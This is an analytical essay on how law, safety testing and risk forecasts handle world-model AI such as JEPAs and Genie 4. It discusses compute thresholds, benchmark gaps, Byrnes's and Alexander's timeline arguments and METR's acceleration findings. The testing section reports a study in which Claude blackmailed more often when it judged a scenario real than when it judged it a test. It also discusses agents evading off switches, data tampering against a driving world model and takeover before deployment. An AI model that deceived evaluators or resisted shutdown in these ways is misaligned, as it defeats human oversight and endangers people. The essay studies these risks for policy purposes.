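V-JEPA 2 would fall outside the usual test in the EU's guideline even with ten times the compute, because it outputs embeddings rather than language, pictures or video. Genie 4 turns text into video, so it easily meets the output half of the test. The guideline therefore covers Genie 4, a simulator with no goals, more readily than V-JEPA 2, which plans toward a goal.

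The step that enables V-JEPA 2 to plan also takes very little compute. At the same rate, 62 hours of robot video contain about 1.1 × 10⁸ tokens, so training the 300-million-parameter predictor takes roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations per pass. Even a hundred passes would use less than 1% as much compute as the video stage. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. A customer could therefore add actions, an objective and a planner to a large video model without taking on any of the provider's duties.

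### Who has to publish a safety framework?

These laws largely leave safety frameworks to the startups' discretion. California requires a framework only if a company meets a revenue condition and has a model above 10²⁶ operations. AMI's funding doesn't count toward the first condition because it is investment, and the company would also need a large enough model. Ineffable Intelligence is in the same position because it has no product. World Labs will meet the revenue condition once AMD owns it, since the law counts affiliates, but it would still need a large enough model.

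SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only by developers of frontier models. Unless AMI trained a far larger model than any JEPA it has published, the rule would not cover LeCun's promise that agents built to his design will be safe.

Google, by contrast, must publish a framework, assuming its largest Gemini models exceed 10²⁶ operations. But the law requires that framework to cover only models that pass the threshold themselves, and Genie 4 might not. An agent that combined Genie 4 with Gemini would be partly covered because of Gemini, which is one practical advantage of hybrids.

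California's legislators foresaw part of the problem, writing in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. But it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Both are much easier when a definition relies on compute than when it relies on an agent's planning horizon.

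For now, enforcement concentrates on LLM companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026. This focus is sensible while the serious incidents involve LLMs, but it gives little warning of danger from other kinds of AI.

### Rules that apply whatever the compute

A warehouse robot has to be safe to work beside even if its controller was very cheap to train. In Europe, this falls mainly under machinery law, which the EU has just changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, puts the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery solely in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission still has to write those requirements, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For AI in other regulated products, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply only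 from August 2028. The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

Other sectors where world models may operate have their own regulators. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions the American authorities for aviation, medical devices and nuclear power. Self-driving cars also come under rules on physical safety, certification and liability. Those rules still apply to a car that runs on an Odyssey-3 policy, even though its developers needed only 20 hours of driving data.

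These laws suit the harm that world-model companies are most likely to cause soon, such as a robot crushing someone's hand, but they are much less suited to dangerous agents. A certifier examines a machine in its intended use, but a capable planner might do something nobody intended. And an agent that a laboratory runs on its own computers may never become a product. Byrnes thinks the dangerous system would take over before anyone deployed it. The summaries of internal risk that California requires would be the right kind of tool, but the world-model startups don't have to file them.

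In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford HAI policy brief, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) recommend tying safeguards to how people use a system. They argue that thresholds set for each class of model are easy to game or outgrow, and that rules should get stricter as a system comes closer to physical action or safety-critical decisions. Co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, which would benefit from light rules on model development. The proposal is still good for hospitals and roads, since a model that is harmless in one setting may be lethal in another. But like product law, it doesn't cover what happens inside the laboratory.

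### What the tests measure

In most tests for dangerous capabilities, evaluators give a model a written task and examine its answer. Tran observes that they developed their methods for systems whose outputs and reasoning people can read. A JEPA returns a list of numbers, so a tester may discover a flaw only when a robot acts on those numbers.

Researchers have begun to build other tests, and Zhang and colleagues review several. VBench scores how good a generated video looks, while VideoPhy and PhyGenBench check whether it shows common-sense physics. WorldArena also checks whether a model is useful for training and planning robot behaviour. LIBERO measures how well robots handle objects in simulation. The brief concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. High scores can hide weak physics, and leading models still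 break basic physical rules.

Two studies that Tran cites support this conclusion. One rated leading world models for driving and robotics on several safety criteria, and none averaged above 3 out of 4. Cars swerved for no reason and grippers passed into solid surfaces. The other found almost no correlation between how realistic a generated video looked and how well it followed physics, so an inspector will learn very little from judging the videos by eye.

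Better versions of these benchmarks would still leave out most of what matters for dangerous agency, because they measure competence. A planner with a perfect model of physics would score very well, and it would also be better at carrying out a harmful plan. A high score is reassuring when the concern is that a robot might drop a patient, but an agent that might resist correction needs closer scrutiny if it scores well.

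Testers could learn a lot about that second kind of danger without any text. They could move the goal further away until the agent starts to fail, as JEPA researchers already do, and track how that distance grows from one model to the next. In a simulation, they could let a person block the robot's way or reach for its off switch, and count how often the planner works around them. If the planner is explicit, they could compare the predicted cost of each plan with the actual result to see how much the planner exploits errors in its model. The bets in Richens and colleagues' proof suggest another test, which would work even on an agent that outputs only movements. These tests would probably find nothing alarming in today's robot arms, but the results would provide a baseline for later ones.

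An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tran cites an Anthropic study of 16 LLMs in simulated workplaces, in which Claude used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% when it thought it was a test. She suggests that an agent with a good world model might be even better at telling the difference. There is no direct evidence for this yet, but it is plausible, since an agent that knows how cups behave could recognise a generated kitchen when its cups drift or vanish. Simulated tests might then be least reliable for the most capable agents, and at least some testing would have to happen in real rooms.

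Someone may also have tampered with the simulator. In February 2026, researchers altered the spatial data that a driving world model receives, so that its videos left out vehicles or shifted lanes. The videos still looked normal, and human judges rated the attack successful in up to 55% of cases. Planning got about 20% worse in a system trained on these videos. Tran points out that the US military's manual for testing AI-enabled systems doesn't cover whether the simulated world used in training was trustworthy.

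Her primer mostly asks questions and makes few firm recommendations. She suggests that if testing before release works less well for world models, regulators may have to rely more on monitoring, recalls and liability. In that case, she suggests, they may also have to rely more on safeguards that don't depend on observed behaviour, such as limits built into the design or monitors that can intervene while the system runs. Recalls and liability make sense for a delivery robot with a steering fault, but they are a poor defence against an agent that could cause irreversible harm, because they take effect after the damage is done.

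The Stanford brief is more specific, recommending that the US standards agency NIST develop shared evaluation methods and that field tests continue until those methods are ready. It also recommends that independent evaluators choose the test conditions, since an agency that buys a self-driving shuttle may otherwise have to test it in the seller's simulator. Finally, it calls for a time-stamped record of what a machine perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. Developers of an explicit planner could easily add the predicted cost of the chosen plan, so that investigators could tell whether a failure came from a bad prediction or a bad objective.

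### Would low compute defeat regulation?

Byrnes thinks even much better rules would fail. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that human-level AI of the kind he expects would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. At 10¹⁴ operations per second, such a card would take 32 years to reach the EU's lower threshold and 32,000 years to reach California's. He also guesses that it would take no more than about 30 person-years to get from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence. A team of 30 could do that in a year, the time between California's annual reviews.

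This is also why Byrnes worries that criticism of LLMs deflects scrutiny from researchers who want to replace them with something stronger. He says nearly everyone he can think of in this line of work already describes it in terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes they are sincere and will convince regulators as they have convinced themselves.

The two policy papers from July 2026 partly support his claim. Tran opens with the limits of learning from text and ends by urging policymakers to help American and allied laboratories lead in world models, and the Stanford brief asks for public funding for the field. But both devote many pages to the risks of world models and call for more scrutiny, so criticism of LLMs hasn't simply served as cover. Some of the safety language is also accurate, at least for narrow robots with explicit planners.

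Existing world models also give little evidence that compute will stop mattering. Zhang and colleagues write that progress depends on both computing power and records of actions and their results, which are scarce. The self-driving company Wayve found that its world model improved predictably with more data and compute, much as LLMs do. Early benchmarks cited by Tran suggest that JEPAs need 1.5 to 6 times less training data than generative models, a useful reduction but far too small to fit a general agent on a gaming graphics card.

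Byrnes could reply that his forecast concerns an algorithm nobody has found yet, and that his evidence is the human brain. Wayve's results can't refute that, but they make it less likely that the programs now attracting investment are the ones he fears. They also suggest that regulators will be able to see those programs grow, because collecting action data on a large scale requires fleets of robots or vehicles, which are hard to hide. Regulators could ask about these fleets as they now ask about data centres. The Stanford brief's proposal for public pools of action data would make fleets a less reliable sign of these programs, though it would also stop a few companies from controlling the field.

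There is a similar conflict over open publication. Byrnes thinks dangerous AI will come from researchers who play with small models and post the results online, and he considers a ban on this too unlikely to be worth discussing. But most of what outsiders know about the faults of JEPAs also comes from open work. LeCun's colleagues reported the encoder that lost the robot arm, and Hu could find faults in LeWorldModel because its training method was public. If capable agents will need large fleets and a lot of compute, publishing methods helps critics more than it helps a reckless developer. If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, the last chance to stop a method from spreading may be before it is published. For models as small and narrow as today's JEPAs, the benefit of letting critics find faults seems to outweigh the risk, but that judgement should change if a model that needs little compute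 began to plan competently across many unrelated tasks.

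## How should forecasts of AI risk change?

Someone who comes to believe the missing-world-model objection should usually expect dangerous agents to arrive later, but not necessarily to do less harm. Another method may produce a dangerous agent even if LLMs never do, and that agent may be harder to control. Whether expected harm rises or falls depends on a few probabilities that nobody knows well, but simple arithmetic shows which of them matter most.

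### Splitting the forecast

Take a fixed date, such as the end of 2040. The chance that at least one dangerous agent exists by then is

P(agent) = P(objection false) × P(agent | objection false) + P(objection true) × P(agent | objection true).

People who dismiss AI risk because LLMs lack world models are setting the last factor to zero, which their objection doesn't justify.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the objection is false, and in that case a 40% chance of a dangerous agent by 2040. If the objection is true, developers need a new method, so the chance falls to 20%. Then

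P(agent) = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34.

A forecaster who ignored the objection would say 0.40. One who gave it the same 30% chance of being true, but thought it would remove all the risk if true, would say 0.28.

A forecast of harm also needs the chance that such an agent causes a catastrophe. Suppose this is 0.2 for an agent based on an LLM and 0.5 for a planner with an explicit world model, because the planner has not picked up human restraint from human writing. The total is now

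0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.056 + 0.030 = 0.086.

Someone who rejects the objection gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. So the person who doubts LLMs expects fewer dangerous agents but slightly more catastrophe. With the other inputs unchanged, the results for different degrees of belief are:

| Chance that the objection is true | Dangerous agent by 2040 | Catastrophe | Share of the catastrophe risk from planners |
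|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.082 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.34 | 0.086 | 35% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.090 | 56% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.100 | 100% |

The total risk barely changes, while its source changes completely. But the small rise in the total is fragile. Belief in the objection raises it only if

P(agent | objection true) × P(catastrophe | planner) > P(agent | objection false) × P(catastrophe | LLM agent),

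and in the example this is 0.10 against 0.08. If the planner's chance of causing a catastrophe were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the two sides would be equal and the objection would make no difference to the total. At 0.3, the person with a 30% belief in the objection would get 0.074, which is below 0.08. Halving the chance that anyone builds a dangerous planner by 2040 would give 0.071.

The risk from LLM agents matters just as much to the forecast. If an LLM agent had a 0.3 chance of causing a catastrophe, the forecast would be 0.12 for someone who rejects the objection and 0.114 for someone who gives it a 30% chance of being right. People who think LLM agents are nearly as dangerous as planners should therefore find the objection reassuring, and people who think LLM agents pose little danger should find it worrying. In public debate, the two groups often seem to react the opposite way.

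The change also depends on the date being forecast. For the end of 2030, one might put the chance of a dangerous agent at 0.2 if the objection is false and only 0.02 if it is true. Someone who gives the objection a 30% chance of being true would then put the risk of catastrophe at 0.031, compared with 0.04 for someone who rejects it. A person can consistently think that the objection, if true, means less risk over the next few years and more over the next few decades.

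The calculation treats every dangerous agent as either an LLM or a planner, so it leaves out hybrids. It also uses a single probability, 30%, for an objection that is stronger in some settings than others. LLM agents have already worked out unfamiliar games and broken into another company's systems, so 30% is probably too high for computer networks, though it may be too low for factories and roads. A separate forecast for each would be sensible.

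### Alexander's argument from past paradigms

The hardest input to estimate is the chance of a dangerous agent if the objection is true, because that depends on when a successor to LLMs arrives. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that one could arrive soon. He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), but denies that AGI must therefore be far off.

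Alexander lists the landmarks on the way to modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. He then asks which of these steps the critics would go back to. LeCun accepts deep learning and thinks the field went wrong with LLMs. So in his view the field needs one more advance about as big as the transformer, which is only nine years old.

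To turn this into a forecast, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. One way to derive his figures is to assume that we are looking at the current paradigm at a random moment in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that is already over, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it has lasted t years so far, its whole life is t/u years. It will last more than x further years only if t/u is greater than t + x, which means that u is less than t/(t + x). Therefore

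P(no new paradigm for x more years) = t/(t + x).

With t = 9, the chance of no new paradigm for three more years is 9/12, so the chance of one within three years is 25%. The chance of one within nine years is 1 − 9/18, or 50%. If the world needs an advance as big as deep learning, t is 16, and the chance is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen. Alexander points out that three to five years is about as long as people who believe in LLMs expect to wait for AGI.

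The formula also gives a 25% chance that the next paradigm takes more than 27 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81. Alexander's argument therefore counts equally against being sure that AGI is far away and being sure that it is near.

### Testing the argument

The result depends heavily on which landmark starts the clock:

| Starting point | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance by the end of 2031 |
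|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

The choice isn't arbitrary, because each date stands for an advance of a certain size, and chain of thought is clearly too small an advance to satisfy LeCun. But nobody can measure the size of an advance that hasn't happened yet. Someone who thinks the missing piece is as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron can use Alexander's method to conclude that it is probably decades away.

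Six past landmarks are also too few to test the rule. A forecaster using it in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have given a 50% chance that the next landmark would come by 1985, but it came in 2010. Under the rule, a wait that long had a 21% chance, so this doesn't refute it. Alexander chose these six landmarks because they led to LLMs. A list of every method that researchers once thought revolutionary would be much longer, and most of those methods would have led nowhere.

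The biggest gap in the argument seems to be that a new paradigm may not be the right one. LeCun considers the transformer a revolution that still didn't lead to human-level AI, and the next revolution may not lead there either. If each new paradigm has an even chance of being the one that works, a 50% chance that the next one arrives within nine years means only a 25% chance that it arrives by then and works.

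Alexander answers two other objections himself. One is that later discoveries are harder because researchers have already made the easy ones. He replies that fields also gain researchers as they age, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. Because he thinks AI has gained researchers faster than almost any other science, he treats his figures as an upper limit on the wait.

The other objection is that an idea takes years to become a product. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time building bigger computers, which now exist, so a laboratory that found a new method in 2030 could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

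The record of the world-model programs is a reason to doubt this. LeCun published his design in 2022 while working at Meta, which had plenty of computing power, and more than four years later the published systems can move cups and open drawers. The idea of training an agent inside a learned world dates from 2018, and by 2025 the best-known system based on it found a diamond in 0.7% of its Minecraft games. The developers of these systems needed recordings of actions and better planning methods, which Alexander's data centres don't provide.

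We can now check the invented 20% in the first example. Starting from the transformer, the formula gives a 61% chance of a new paradigm by the end of 2040. For the 20% to hold, a new paradigm would need about a one-in-three chance of leading to a dangerous agent by then. That seems plausible, since the paradigm might be the wrong one, arrive too late to mature, or produce safe agents.

Alexander's second argument does not depend on dates. He thinks the leading laboratories won't risk anything else as long as bigger LLMs keep getting better. If progress stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing alternatives and then resume progress at the old pace. This assumes that one of those alternatives works. It also underestimates how much the laboratories are already doing. Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study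 new architectures. Years of such research before LLMs stall would make a quick switch more likely, unless the research found nothing, which would make one less likely.

### What weak results today can tell us

One robot arm needs 16 seconds to choose a movement. How soon the successors of such a slow system could become a threat depends on how suddenly a new method would improve.

Byrnes thinks the improvement would be very sudden. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he estimates that going from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, over no more than about two years. He doesn't rule out that it would happen in a single training run, perhaps within a week. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that LLMs lead to superintelligence, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

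His reason is that LLMs get a head start by imitating people, while a method without imitation has to learn language and everything else from scratch. Nobody will take much notice of such a method until it does something that LLMs can't. By then, researchers will have solved nearly every problem that could have kept it from reaching superintelligence. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

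One commenter on the essay estimates that a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from the level of a skilled human to far above the best player, and notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. The same commenter expects early versions of a new method to run on large clusters alongside LLMs, and to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Another commenter points out that evolution built the brain in small steps, each useful on its own, so a partial copy of the brain should be useful too. Byrnes answers that even if a partial copy is useful, LLMs might already be better at everything it can do.

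I can't be settled by argument alone, but the disagreement has a clear effect on the forecast.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance of a successor within three years. If methods improve gradually, a successor that close would probably look impressive already, so the chance of results as weak as today's might be only 20%. If the successor is further off, that chance might be 90%. Today's weak results would then lower the estimate from 25% to about 7%. If Byrnes is right, weak results are about equally likely whether the successor is close or further off, and the estimate stays at 25%.

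LLMs and the published JEPAs improved gradually, which makes the lower figure more plausible for AMI and similar programs. That history is weaker evidence about a method that nobody has heard of.

### Byrnes's dates, and the case for longer ones

In 2025 Byrnes expected superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He doubted it would take less than five years because of how far researchers had got, so even he gives some weight to the present state of research.

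In early 2026 he spoke to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He gave no new overall range, but repeated that the last stretch would take at most a year or two. He no longer says that LLMs will "plateau", because, like chess engines, they may keep improving in some ways without ever matching the brain in others. He also conceded that he probably would not have predicted how capable LLMs have become. He put his probability of doom at 90%.

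If we spread his 2025 range evenly, there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2040. If we also treat his 90% as the chance of catastrophe once it exists, someone who gives the objection a 30% chance, and otherwise keeps the numbers of the first example, gets

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.191.

That is more than twice the 0.08 for someone who rejects the objection. The chance of a dangerous agent also rises, from 0.40 to 0.43. So a person can think Byrnes is probably wrong even though his scenario accounts for most of their forecast.

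One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objects that the success of LLMs is the only reason people expect AGI so soon. If LLMs turn out to be a dead end, the reader sees no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. Neuroscientists have looked for the brain's core algorithm for a long time without finding it.

This is a good objection to anyone who keeps a short timeline out of habit. A forecast for the case where LLMs fall short can't rely on the trend in LLM progress. But it shouldn't return to what people believed before LLMs, because the data centres and trained engineers would still exist. Another reader adds that computing has only recently become cheap enough for many groups to run experiments at the scale of the human brain. A training run with as many operations as a brain performs in a lifetime (very roughly 3 × 10²³) cost about $200,000 in 2025 and may cost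 $30,000 by 2030. That reader still gives only about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade if current progress stalls. Alexander's formula gives a 53% chance of a new paradigm within ten years, and much of the difference is probably because a new paradigm could appear well before a working general agent.

### The forecasts of LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun has made some predictions specific enough to check. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. GPT-4 handled such questions easily just over a year later. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that the LLM paradigm would last another three to five years, and that within five years nobody sensible would use LLMs as the central part of an AI system. That could still happen by January 2030, but nearly two years after he said it,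 LLMs are still at the centre of the strongest systems.

His forecast at Brown for his own field is far more cautious. He said it would have a good path within five years at best and, according to *Yann LeCun Declares LLMs a 'Dead End' for Human-Level AI*, added that the problem is "almost certainly much harder than we think". His record is a reason to discount his claims about the limits of LLMs, but not a reason to think he is too pessimistic about world models. Anyone who trusts him on both subjects should put the chance of a dangerous planner by 2031 close to zero.

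Hassabis's estimate is harder to use. He gives a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, and thinks existing techniques, with some further innovation, might otherwise reach AGI. His 50% is not the same as the chance that the objection is true, because a missing idea might have nothing to do with world models. His company might also add the idea to an LLM. If the resulting system stayed as mild as an LLM, its chance of causing a catastrophe would be 0.2 rather than a planner's 0.5, and the total in the example would be 0.06 rather than 0.09.

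### Could LLMs find their own successor?

The two halves of the forecast depend on each other if LLMs can do the research that leads to their own replacement. Marblestone told Transformer that an LLM might invent a way to keep learning after training "because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks leaving the current paradigm will be too hard for LLMs. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

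LLMs can already make some discoveries that people have missed, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it proved the cycle double cover conjecture. But learning methods are harder to verify than proofs, which a computer can check completely, because a method that works in a small experiment may still fail in a large one.

The best measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

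The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that it's unclear how far this evidence applies to messier work.

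Even so, the finding should raise the chance of a dangerous LLM agent, conditional on the objection being false. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report similarly but allows that bottlenecks may yet appear. Suppose the finding raises that chance, measured by 2040, from 0.4 to 0.6. The estimated catastrophe risk is then 0.12 for someone who rejects the objection and 0.114 for someone who gives it a 30% chance of being true. The faster LLMs improve, the more reassuring the objection would be if it were true.

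The finding applies less to the search for a new paradigm, which is not a well-specified task. If the whole search went twice as fast, Alexander's 25% would come after 18 months instead of three years, and his 50% after four and a half years. But if AI doubled only the speed of the programming, and the other half of the work, such as collecting robot data, took as long as before, the search would go only 1.33 times as fast. The 50% would then come after almost seven years.

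### Results that should change the estimate

Byrnes suggested two good tests of the objection in his interview with Shapira. In the first, a person spends a year inventing a strange programming language and puts none of it on the internet. Byrnes guesses that an LLM agent would use the language less well than its inventor. In the second, an LLM gets a joystick, an oddly shaped robot body and a month to practise, with no reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects it to do badly.

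Suppose an LLM agent has an 80% chance of passing the language test if the objection is false and a 20% chance if it is true. If the agent passes, a 30% belief in the objection should fall to about 10%. A pass should also raise the chance of a dangerous LLM agent, so the overall forecast would probably go up.

These results would be worth watching for:

| Result | How the forecast should change |
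|---|---|
| An LLM agent masters a new language or machine through practice, without retraining | The objection is less likely, and dangerous LLM agents are more likely |
| LLM agents stop improving at long, open-ended work for two years despite more computing power | The objection is more likely, and near-term risk is lower |
| A JEPA or an agent trained in a simulator completes a task lasting hours, given only the final goal | Dangerous planners are likely sooner |
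| JEPA planning on real robots still covers only seconds at the end of 2028 | Dangerous planners are likely later, unless progress is as sudden as Byrnes expects |
| A system that does not learn by imitation does valuable intellectual work that LLMs cannot do | Dangerous planners are much more likely, perhaps within two years |
| An LLM designs a learning method that beats the best human designs at large scale | Both kinds of agent are likely sooner |
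| METR finds similar acceleration at several developers, including on tasks without clear answers | Dangerous LLM agents are likely sooner, and new methods probably are too |

Forecasts should give much less weight to funding and labels. In March 2026 Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding. A company's valuation reflects what investors hope for, and a new name for an old product is even weaker evidence. A planner that still works when its goal is hours away instead of seconds away would be much better evidence.
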